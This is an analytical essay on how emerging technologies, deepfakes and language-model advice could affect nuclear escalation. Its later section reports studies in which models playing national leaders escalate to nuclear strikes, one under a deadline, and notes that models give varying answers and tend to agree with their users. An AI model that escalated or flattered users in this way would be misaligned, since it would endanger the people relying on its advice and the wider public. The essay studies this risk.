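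Ukraine's raid on Russia's bombers was too mild a test to show that leaders don't feel pressure to use their nuclear weapons before losing them. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that about 200 of Russia's roughly 1,700 deployed long-range warheads are for bombers. Losing every bomber would still have left the missiles and submarines intact. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the raid could not have been the start of a nuclear attack. Moscow also had reasons to stay on good terms with Trump, and its negotiators met Ukraine's in Istanbul the next day. Putin might have seen an American attack on the same bases very differently. It is also unclear how closely Moscow's calm public statements matched what he was hearing in private.

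### Missile defence as a threat

Missile defences can frighten an enemy as much as offensive weapons. Suppose a country with 100 single-warhead missiles faces a defence that stops 80% of incoming missiles. If the country launches all 100, about 20 get through. But if an enemy first strike has already destroyed 90, on average only two of the remaining ten get through, and there is about an 11% chance that none does. A defence that could not cope with a full attack might therefore come fairly close to stopping retaliation after a successful first strike. Officials in Moscow and Beijing have worried for decades about a first strike combined with missile defence.

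For years, American governments said that their national missile defence was meant to stop missiles from North Korea and perhaps Iran. In January 2025 Trump ordered a far more ambitious system, which he later named Golden Dome, to defend against missiles from any adversary, including "peer" ones. The order called for interceptors in space and for ways to stop missiles before launch. It also said the system would guarantee America's own second strike.

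Russia and China called the American Golden Dome project "deeply destabilizing" in a joint statement on 8 May 2025, during Xi Jinping's visit to Moscow. They objected that it would put weapons in space and that it ignored the link between offensive and defensive arms. When Trump presented the plan later that month, the Chinese foreign ministry accused the United States of seeking absolute security for itself at other countries' expense and urged it to abandon the project. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, was milder, calling Golden Dome a sovereign matter for the United States and saying events would require talks on strategic stability. In September, Putin offered to keep to the limits of New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, for a year after it expired in February 2026. He warned that American interceptors in space could undo that effort.

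The Russian government has answered missile defence mostly by building weapons to get around it. In October 2025 Putin announced tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. He first presented both in 2018 as a reply to American defences. Golden Dome can't have caused these projects, which are much older, but it gives Moscow a reason to keep funding them.

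The same caution applies to China. Its arsenal has grown to more than 600 warheads, and the Pentagon expects over 1,000 by 2030. Researchers found its three large new fields of missile silos on satellite images in 2021, four years before Trump's order. Chinese experts had complained about American missile defence long before that, so those defences may well have contributed to the buildup. But Tong Zhao's *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024) attributes much of it to politics. The paper argues that Xi and those around him see a larger arsenal as a symbol of national power that will make a hostile West treat China with more respect. If so, China might have built the silos even without an American shield.

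Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the Golden Dome system under discussion in Washington might cost about $3.5 trillion over twenty years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys for less than defenders can add interceptors, and AI would have to learn to spot the decoys from data that Russia and China have strong reasons to hide or falsify. But Russian and Chinese military planners have to prepare for the system they might face in 2040, and they may well assume that it will work better than American sceptics think.

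### When technology encourages restraint

Most writing on this subject describes how new technology could frighten a leader into escalation. The Livermore study is useful partly because it also covers how technology could hold a leader back. Durkalec and colleagues divide a regional war that turns nuclear into five decisions: whether to make nuclear threats, whether to use a few weapons, how to answer limited use by the enemy, whether to expand the attacks, and whether to fight an all-out nuclear war. For each one, they consider how combinations of technologies would affect the leader's understanding of the situation and the appeal of the options.

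Emerging technologies can increase or reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly. Communications networks that repair themselves could reduce it by reassuring a leader that orders will still get through after an attack. Defences that stop some incoming weapons could do the same for the country that has them. A leader who wants to show resolve could demonstrate a new conventional weapon or temporarily disable an enemy air defence unit instead of ordering a nuclear alert. The enemy might miss the message or be unimpressed by damage it can reverse, but Durkalec and colleagues note that nuclear signals have often failed too. In 1962 the American nuclear alert seems to have impressed Soviet leaders less than the general build-up of forces around the Caribbean.

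The balance can also change during a war. Some cyber weapons work only once, and fighting uses up drones and satellites. A capability that made a leader fear for the country's nuclear forces in the first week might be gone by the fourth. By then, both sides would also have learned how well the other's technology works.

Durkalec and colleagues think that strategic, military, legal, moral and emotional considerations may dominate the decision in many cases. Whether a government interprets an attack on its satellites as the start of a nuclear strike probably depends on how suspicious it already was. The two recent cases fit this view fairly well. Russia's reaction to the loss of its bombers makes sense given who attacked and what Moscow wanted from Washington, and Xi's ideas about power seem to have had a good deal of influence on China's build-up.

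The study's weakness is that it rules out almost nothing. Its central table covers five decisions and six kinds of effect, and all thirty cells contain both a plus and a minus. Durkalec and colleagues relied on reasoning and existing literature rather than experiments, and they say that no analysis can foresee every way technologies will interact. The wargame produced a more specific result, with restraint among teams that feared a weakness and aggression among those that held an advantage. However, it kept the political relationship between the two countries the same for every team, so it can't show how much that relationship matters.

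## Can fabricated images and messages mislead leaders in a crisis?

A suspicious government may misread a rival's attack or believe a false story about what the rival is about to do. The story might come from a forged letter, an old video with a new caption, or a deepfake (a video, image or recording that AI has generated or altered to show something that never happened).

False material can affect a nuclear decision if a leader sees or hears it and believes it, if analysts fail to catch it before it enters a briefing, or if it makes the public so angry that the leader feels unable to back down. The best evidence is for the first of these, and it comes from two cases in Pakistan, neither of which required AI.

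### Two false messages in Pakistan

On 28 November 2008, during the terrorist attack on Mumbai, a man telephoned Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari. He said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and threatened military action. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, presidential staff had skipped the usual check on the caller because tension was so high. Pakistan's air force went on high alert for about a day. A diplomat confirmed the account to Reuters. According to Reuters, Dawn also reported that the same caller had tried to reach the US secretary of state, Condoleezza Rice, but that checks by her officials had stopped him.

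Pakistan's information minister said the call came from a verified Indian foreign ministry number, while Mukherjee called it a hoax, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *India dismisses hoax call claim* (2008). Rice telephoned Mukherjee in the middle of the night to ask why he had made the call. The Hindu's *MEA added to confusion over 2008 hoax call to Zardari*, which is based on leaked US cables, suggests that India's foreign ministry may have accidentally added to the confusion. The evidence for the alert comes largely from Pakistani officials, who were trying to get Western governments to restrain India. Even so, this is the clearest known case of an apparently false message leading a nuclear power to put its armed forces on alert.

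In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was "a Nuclear state too". He was responding to a fabricated article in which an Israeli defence minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear retaliation if it intervened in Syria. NTI notes that the article named the wrong person as Israel's defence minister, so a basic check would have exposed it. Israel denied making the threat, and Asif deleted the post. Pakistani officials complained that he had consulted nobody, according to The Times of Israel's *Pakistani officials chide defense minister for Israel nuclear threat*.

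### The fighting of May 2025

On 7 May 2025 India fired missiles at Pakistan in retaliation for an attack in which gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-run Kashmir. Pakistan, which denied any role in the attack, struck back, and the two countries fought for about four days. Many false reports spread during the fighting. Khan, Raj and Khan (2025) collected 1,200 social media posts for their Center for the Study of Organized Hate report, *Inside the Misinformation and Disinformation War*. They started from claims that fact-checkers had already identified, so their sample can't show how much of what people saw was false.

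Most of the fakes on both sides were crude. People often reposted old or unrelated footage as news. For example, they passed off Israeli air strikes on Gaza as Indian strikes on Pakistan, a plane crash in Philadelphia as the destruction of Karachi's port, and video game clips as air combat.

AI-generated fakes also spread during the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan. An AI-generated picture of a ruined stadium in Rawalpindi drew 9.6 million views, and Pakistani accounts spread AI images of an Indian fighter pilot in captivity. The deepfake that got furthest into the news showed the Pakistani army's spokesman, Ahmed Sharif Chaudhry, appearing to admit the loss of two fighter jets. It seems to combine real footage of his news conference with fabricated material, according to The Express Tribune's *No, DG ISPR did not admit loss of JF-17 jets*. Bellingcat's *India-Pakistan Conflict*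 (2025) reports that users had shared it nearly 700,000 times by 9 May. The Indian channel News18 Bangla broadcast part of it as fact and later took its video down, according to the fact-checking site Alt News. A deepfake of Donald Trump threatening to "destroy Pakistan" had little impact because Indian fact-checkers exposed it quickly.

Some politicians and news channels repeated false claims. Kiren Rijiju, a minister in India's national government, shared a post about a naval attack on Karachi that used a picture from a 2023 exercise. Several Indian channels reported that Pakistan's army chief was under arrest and that Indian troops had taken Islamabad. India's Press Information Bureau said it had rebutted at least seven false claims. Pakistan lifted its ban on the platform X, and media in both countries said it did so to get its own version of events out.

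The fabrication closest to nuclear matters appeared on the night of 12 May, after the ceasefire. Indian accounts posted near-identical claims of a radiation leak in Pakistan, with hospital photographs from the Covid pandemic and a forged government letter. Had the campaign appeared during the fighting, Pakistani leaders might have seen it as an attempt to justify an attack on nuclear sites, but that is speculation.

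Khan and colleagues write that disinformation "fed into real-world escalation" and pushed decision-makers into more rigid positions. They document its effects on newsrooms and audiences but do not connect any strike, alert or order to a false post. The fakes probably did not mislead either government about the main events, because Pakistan knew that its army chief was free and India knew that its navy had not attacked Karachi.

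The claim about public pressure is harder to assess. Both governments accepted a ceasefire within days, whatever their publics had been told. False reports of victory might have made it easier to stop fighting, if people on each side believed they had won. Experiments suggest that AI video adds less to public anger than one might expect. In a study of 5,750 Americans summarised in PoliSciData's *Deepfakes Fool Voters*, deepfakes of public officials misled people no more than false headlines or audio did. In *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations*, AI-generated video changed people's feelings and foreign policy preferences no more than a long written text did. But in an older experiment that PsyPost describes, deepfakes lowered people's opinion of the politicians in them even when viewers correctly suspected a fake.

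### Can people tell what is real?

People are slightly better than chance at spotting fakes. A 2024 review of 56 studies found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. The recent experiments mostly found higher accuracy. The table shows the share of correct answers separately for genuine and fake material.

| Experiment | Material | Genuine | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) | Video | 79% | 72% |
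| *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) | Voice with video | 78% | 71% |
| Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* | Voice | 64% | 71% |
| Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* | Still images, analysts before training | 67% | 78% |

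People are also poor judges of their own ability to spot fakes. The participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, although they misjudged the deepfakes more often. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), 110 people judged the same set of videos twice, with feedback, and their accuracy rose only from 63% to 68%. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 12 percentage points. Being busy might not make a leader much worse at spotting fakes, since listeners in the cognitive load experiment judged 68% of voice clips correctly without a distraction and 66% while doing a second task.

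Intelligence analysts are the closest match to the people who would check a suspicious picture for a president. Kamali and colleagues tested how well 32 of them, all US government employees, could tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Before training they were right 72% of the time, about the same as members of the public on a larger set of similar images. After a 30-minute lesson on the signs of AI generation, their accuracy rose by about 9 points, mostly because they rejected fewer genuine photographs. With so few participants, the true gain could be anywhere between 3 and 15 points. The analysts also had unlimited time and knew that some of the images were fake, and they might have neither advantage in a crisis.

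Kamali and colleagues also describe an organisation that acted on a fake image. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, which delayed 32 services. That was a sensible precaution because a false alarm did so little harm. Putting nuclear forces on alert while somebody checks a video could do far more harm, because the other side might see the alert.

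One experiment, run by NATO staff in late 2025, followed officials from seeing a fake to making a decision. Experienced war planners received accurate reports along with deepfakes made by Reality Defender, a company that sells software to detect them. The planners "repeatedly ignored accurate reporting in favor of a single fabricated video" and ordered military action against a fictional region, according to the company's account in Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military's deepfake weakness*. The account doesn't include the number of participants or a comparison with planners who saw no deepfakes, and the company profits from the conclusion. The European Leadership Network's workshop, which also put deepfakes into a simulated crisis, doesn't fill these gaps.

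### When people stop believing the truth

Müller and Choong compared their 1,768 listeners with a similar group from 2021. Accuracy on fakes fell only slightly, from 72.9% to 71.2%, but accuracy on genuine speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. They conclude that people have become more suspicious without becoming worse at hearing signs of fabrication. But more suspicious listeners should also catch more fakes, and these didn't, so they had probably become worse at telling fake speech from genuine speech. Some of the genuine recordings came from collections published after 2021, which may explain part of the drop.

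This level of accuracy would be of little use to a leader. Suppose one message in ten is fake and the leader judges them as well as these listeners did. Out of 1,000 messages, the leader would reject about 71 of the 100 fakes and about 323 of the 900 genuine ones, so more than four out of five rejected messages would be real.

Warnings can make this worse. In two survey experiments, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow found that telling people about deepfakes didn't help them spot fakes but made them more likely to dismiss real videos (*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*). But the analysts whom Kamali and colleagues trained became less likely to reject genuine photographs.

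An enemy's reassurance is probably the message most at risk of being wrongly dismissed, because a leader who believes a false one may lose part of the country's forces, while rejecting a true one may feel merely cautious. Leaders had reasons to distrust an enemy's reassurances long before deepfakes, and the KGB treated evidence of NATO's defensive precautions as a possible sign of attack. Now that recordings can be convincingly faked, a suspicious adviser has a respectable argument for ignoring a recorded appeal for calm. Someone caught on a genuine recording can also claim it is a fake, an advantage the legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call the liar's dividend. A government could use it to disown a threat it had really made, and its rival would have to guess whether the threat still stood.

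### Leaders' own posts

Leaders also post genuine threats, which their rivals have to interpret. In January 2018 Donald Trump told Kim Jong Un on Twitter that his own nuclear button was "much bigger & more powerful". In *Escalation by Tweet*, a study for King's College London, Williams and Drew (2020) argue that such posts differ from older diplomatic messages because they are instant, informal and public. A post meant to look tough to voters may sound like a plan of attack to a foreign government, an effect they call collateral messaging.

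A crisis between the United States and Iran began with an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad on 31 December 2019. Three days later an American drone killed the Iranian general Qasem Soleimani. Between 31 December and 9 January, Trump and two of his cabinet members posted 136 tweets about the crisis, and three Iranian leaders posted 35. On 4 January Trump threatened to strike 52 Iranian sites, while Secretary of State Mike Pompeo posted 23 tweets on 3 and 4 January that mentioned foreign leaders he had contacted and stressed that Washington wanted peace. The two governments had no embassies in each other's capitals, so Iran could not easily ask which message to believe.

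Williams and Drew conclude that tweets are unlikely to start a crisis but could speed one up. In *Mean Tweets*, a talk for the Washington think tank CSIS, the project's researchers had described most tweets as "cheap talk", which proves little because the sender gives up nothing by saying it. Their evidence came from recent crises, a workshop and simulations, the first with three groups of Master's students, according to King's College London. It shows how posts could confuse an adversary, but is weaker evidence that any did. Posts can also help. In June 2019 Trump tweeted that he had called off a strike on Iran because it would have killed 150 people, which gave Tehran some idea of his limits.

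Williams and Drew advised officials to stop tweeting during crises, but Trump has since used posts to announce nuclear decisions. On 1 August 2025 he wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions" in response to posts by Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president. He did not say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or were only nuclear-powered. The Kremlin played the matter down.

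On 30 October Trump posted that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Richard Correll, who was then seeking Senate confirmation to lead STRATCOM, told senators that day that he was reading nothing into the post. Trump's energy secretary said a few days later that the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nevertheless ordered his officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. The post had a documented effect on a nuclear-armed state's policy, but the effect was slow, and both governments had time to clarify what they meant.

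Presidential posts about submarine movements make forgeries more believable, because a rival's staff can no longer assume that a president would never announce such things online. A forger would still have to get the message onto the president's real account, because anyone can check that account.

### Why most fakes would probably fail

Governments have better sources than social media. The officers who assess a missile warning use data from satellites and radars, not viral videos. Leaders can also call each other, as Rice called Mukherjee. A fake is most convincing to people who already expect what it shows, so a forged threat from a friendly country would probably prompt a phone call before an alert.

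These protections work only if people use them. Zardari's staff had a procedure for verifying callers but skipped it because the crisis was serious. Some US offices that track foreign influence campaigns have also shrunk. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours a hard line against US adversaries, says cuts at the FBI, the State Department and the office that oversees the intelligence agencies have greatly weakened this work.

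Sensors such as satellites can show whether tanks have left their bases, but not whether a caller is sincere about plans for tomorrow. In 2008, Pakistan's air force reportedly stayed on alert for about a day even though India's forces had not attacked.

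## Would advice from language models push leaders towards escalation?

Satellites can't show what an enemy intends, so leaders ask their advisers. The advisers may ask a large language model, an AI system that is trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions and write analysis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical staff officer at the American command in Europe who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack.

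Whether advice from language models would make war more likely depends on what the models recommend and how people respond. Nearly all the evidence is about what models choose, and most of it comes from simulations in which a model plays the leader instead of advising one. A model that fired nuclear weapons in every simulation would do no harm as an adviser if leaders ignored it, and a cautious model could do harm by persuading a leader that the enemy was bluffing.

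### Models in the leader's chair

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models. In each simulation, copies of one model played eight invented countries for fourteen days. Every day, each country chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. All the models escalated, often suddenly and without a clear pattern, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. According to a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, the most escalatory model was the only one not trained with human feedback. In that training, people score a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people prefer.

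*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the scenario. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change its choices. The game had no nuclear options, and developers have since replaced the models, but the study is still the best comparison of models with professionals.

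In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran a more detailed simulation, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One country had better technology and more warheads, the other had a much larger army, and their leaders resembled John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev.

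In every turn, a model first assessed the situation, including how well it could judge its opponent. It then forecast the opponent's next move and gave its confidence in the forecast. Finally, it announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The program shifted territory towards whichever side had chosen the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead ended the game.

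Payne's simulation also included accidents. When a model chose nuclear signalling or anything more extreme, there was a 5 to 15% chance that the program would replace the choice with an action one to three steps more extreme. The opponent saw the new action but could not tell that it was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as tactical nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack or went further. No model chose any of the eight options for concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model took was "Return to Start Line", which made up about 7% of all choices. After a nuclear-level action, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

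| Model | Games at tactical level or above | Games at strategic threat or above | Games with all-out nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when a scenario had a deadline. Without one, it reached the tactical level in 17% of its games and lost every game against another model. With one, it reached that level every time and won most of its games against other models. On turn 15, the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind. It wrote that nuclear use was "extremely dangerous" but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat", then ordered a limited nuclear strike and won. If its six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against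 other models, all six would have been in games with a deadline only about once in 33 times.

When models advise leaders, their forecasts may matter as much as their moves, because leaders often want to know what the enemy will do next. Most forecasts were roughly right, but 6 to 11%, depending on the model, greatly underestimated the opponent's next move. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A leader relying on Claude's forecast would have felt safe. Since every opponent was also a model, the games can't show how well models predict people.

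### Rules that reward escalation

The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that escalated more gained territory, so conceding would normally have lost some, and it is not very surprising that no model conceded. Threats to destroy cities counted in full only after somebody had used a nuclear weapon, which gave both sides a further reason to use one. An all-out nuclear attack could also win the game before the other side had a turn to retaliate, because the program recorded mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. The game therefore left out most of the fear of retaliation that deterrence relies on.

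The models had information about changes in territory but not about the numerical scores behind the options. But the rules did not force them to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling.

The scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the instructions said that an enemy attack was coming and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would mean the end of the country's independence, so "all options must be considered". Both had deadlines, and no scenario without a deadline was as alarming. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

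The share of games with an actual nuclear strike may be a little lower than 95%. That figure covers games that reached the tactical level, which includes every option above the first nuclear strike on the list, and two of these options are threats. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

According to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, the program caused 46 accidental escalations across the 21 games, and the published totals include them. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened because accidents pushed less extreme choices by GPT-5.2 to the top of the scale. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The post criticises the program because its accidents could only cause escalation. In reality, an order can also fail to arrive or a weapon can fail to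 work, and the program simulated neither.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, suspect that goals matter more to escalation than the models do. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with an old border dispute, and let them set their own aims and describe their moves freely. The countries tested weapons as a show of force but avoided war, and avoided it again when one of them, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

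League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike in Payne's game, their players set their own goals and had no menu of actions, and the two researchers say they don't know which difference mattered. Other specialists blame the text that models learn from, which contains far more about coercion and nuclear strategy than about crises that ended quietly. League and Dawson give a small example of models repeating what they have read. In their Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

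To separate these explanations, they propose running one model through one scenario a few hundred times, varying whether it has assigned goals and whether it has a menu. More runs of the same model would not reveal a bias built into it.

If the goals in the prompts turn out to cause the escalation, the models would look less aggressive, but they would still not be safe advisers. A president at war has an objective, and a staff officer would probably include it in the question. A government at war wants something close to "Resolve this dispute on our terms," but it also wants its people to survive, and an officer in a hurry might not think to write that down.

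### The same question asked five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test that doesn't use a game. It has 151 scenarios, about half of them on crises that could escalate and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team came from the think tank CSIS and from Scale AI, a company that works for the Pentagon. The scenarios put real countries in the deciding role, and eight models chose from a short list of actions. The team asked every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

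In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats were far more common, making up 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers for North Korea, compared with about 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be a bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. About a quarter of the answers they reviewed for China mentioned its promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

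GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, but the results may differ because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 choices. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of such games would include it. At 9% per choice, about 95% would. A staff that consulted a model every few hours through a long war would be in a situation closer to the game than to the single question, so even a model that rarely recommended a strike might eventually do so.

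The answers also varied between runs, and all five agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. On 24% of them, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation, and one who favoured a nuclear threat could keep asking until the model recommended it. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios and chose no escalation more often than any other model, but it also chose nuclear use more often than any other.

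An officer would not normally ask a model multiple-choice questions. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to some questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, usually to combine listed options or attach conditions to them. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether a 22% rate of nuclear threats is higher than the rate among experts would be.

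Elbaum and Panter tested whether simple changes could make models more restrained. They repeated one scenario from the wargame by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. The game scored each country's actions from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear strike. Lowering the model's "temperature", which controls how random its word choices are, cut the average score by 48%. Asking the model to write private notes on ways to de-escalate before acting cut it by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. The countries took about six nuclear actions in ten games with the original instructions and none with the de-escalation notes. Adding a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%.

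They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but one small model, one scenario and ten games for each change are thin evidence for that. Their result also adds to the evidence that wording steers the model. Adding fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 halved the escalation, and an officer who asked for notes on ways to show resolve might increase it. Lowering the temperature makes a model give its most likely answer more often, which helps only if that answer is good. They did not measure whether the more restrained countries achieved their aims.

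Models released since 2024 have given mixed results. They explain their choices in the terms that strategists use, and Payne described a distinct style for each of the three he tested. When asked a single question, they almost always avoid nuclear use. In 2024, training with human feedback seemed to protect against escalation. Payne suspects that it explains why GPT-5.2 is usually restrained, but he can't check this from outside OpenAI, and the model was no longer restrained when it faced a deadline. Developers have already released successors to the models he tested.

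People were more restrained in the nearest comparable game, the wargame by Schneider and colleagues described earlier, in which only about nine of the 115 teams used nuclear weapons. Those teams faced no live opponent and gained no territory by escalating, so differences in game design must explain some of the gap between them and Payne's models.

### Too many plausible futures

None of these simulations includes a person who reads the advice. In *GenAI and Synthetic Foresight at the Brink*, James Johnson theorizes about how it might affect such a person. Theories of nuclear crises mostly assume that leaders have too little information and misread what they have. Johnson argues that language models could create the opposite problem by giving a staff a hundred detailed and believable accounts of what the enemy will do next.

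Johnson's argument depends on the difference between forecasting and foresight. Forecasting uses past data to estimate how likely an event is. Foresight means imagining possible futures, including unlikely ones, so that a surprise does less damage. Wargames and planning scenarios are tools for foresight, and the people who write them know that the events in them are invented. A language model can present an invented scenario in the same confident prose as an assessment of real evidence, perhaps with a percentage attached, so a reader may treat it as a prediction. Johnson calls the result synthetic foresight and describes three ways it could make a crisis more dangerous.

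Language models could push leaders towards escalation most directly through repetition. If a model often describes China answering American naval movements near Taiwan with nuclear weapons, planners may come to see this as a normal possibility, although nothing in the historical record suggests it. A model could also misread an enemy's intentions. When Iran retaliated against an American base in Qatar in 2025, it appears to have planned the strike to avoid casualties, and human analysts understood the restraint. Johnson thinks a model might have recorded it simply as aggression. He also expects simulations to affect the crisis itself. If one government raises its alert level because of a simulated scenario, its rival may do the same, which makes the scenario seem correct.

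The KGB's RYAN programme is a partial precedent, since its officers reported signs of an attack to Moscow without believing them. The psychologist Plous found that people can judge a detailed story of nuclear war more likely than nuclear war in general, which also supports the concern about vivid detail.

A small change in how likely a leader thinks an attack is could greatly change how believable an alarm seems. If a week of reading AI-generated scenarios raised a president's estimate of the chance of an attack in a given hour from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, with no change in the enemy or the imaginary sensor described earlier, an alarm from that sensor would seem 91% likely to be real instead of about 50%.

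Johnson supports the theory with existing research and with fictional crises he wrote with the help of language models, so he illustrates the mechanisms without testing them. Some of the evidence he cites contradicts it. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan, hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders who received AI recommendations took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning. Such a delay could be harmful in some crises, but the recommendations slowed these leaders down instead of rushing them into a strike.

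Other writers expect models to help. Johnson cites Holmes and Wheeler, who argue that a machine's unemotional analysis could help leaders understand an adversary and see more room for restraint. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the London defence institute RUSI, suggests that the main effect will be to help people think differently about escalation and bargaining. The same software could encourage either escalation or restraint, depending on what its users ask for. If staff ask for ten ways an attack could begin, a model will list them, but it will also list ten innocent explanations if they ask for those.

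The effect of a model's advice also depends on who reads it. In *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making*, Johnson (2026) uses the psychologist Philip Tetlock's distinction between "foxes", who draw on many ideas and revise their views, and "hedgehogs", who fit events into one big theory. Johnson expects the two types to trust, question and override the same machine advice differently. A hedgehog could be the more dangerous reader, because a language model tends to agree with its user and might give a hedgehog better and better arguments for a fixed belief. But a hedgehog might also ignore any advice that contradicted the theory, including advice to attack.

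### How persuasive is the advice?

Language models can be very persuasive when used to persuade. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI out-persuaded champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Donations are stronger evidence of persuasion than survey answers in which people only say they agree.

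A nuclear decision is still very different from giving money to a cause, which carries little risk. A president would also hear several advisers, most of whom would have read other reports, and staff would normally ask a model for an assessment, not ask it to win an argument. But a model has to defend whatever it recommends, and the benchmark shows that the recommendation can change from one run to the next. An adviser who received a strong case for a nuclear threat would not see the equally strong case against it that the model might have made on another run.

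Tao's student experiment, described earlier, comes closest to testing how advice from a language model affects a nuclear choice, but few of its participants had relevant expertise and none received the same advice from a human.

An experiment with real advisers would need at least five groups. One would get no advice, one would read a model's case for restraint, and one would read a model's case for escalation. The other two would read the same texts under a human officer's name. Without these last two groups, researchers couldn't tell whether advisers were responding to the machine or to a good argument. The alarming advice would also have to be right in some of the crises, because otherwise ignoring all advice would look like good judgment.

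The participants should be serving planners or former officials who work in teams and can question the model, since real users would ask follow-up questions. One member of each team should then brief someone playing the president, who never sees the model's text. The researchers could compare the briefing with that text to see whether any doubts were lost, as they were in the KGB's reports.

It would be hard to recruit enough teams for such an experiment. Suppose 10% of teams would choose a nuclear strike without advice and the researchers wanted to detect a rise to 20%. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 200 teams in each of five groups, or 1,000 in all, and Schneider and colleagues had 115. They could detect smaller effects by asking each team for a number, such as the chance that the enemy is about to attack, before and after the advice. About 63 teams per group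 would then be enough to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, and fewer if each team went through several crises. This would measure the estimate that determines how much a team should trust an alarm, but not whether the team would act on it.

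## Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

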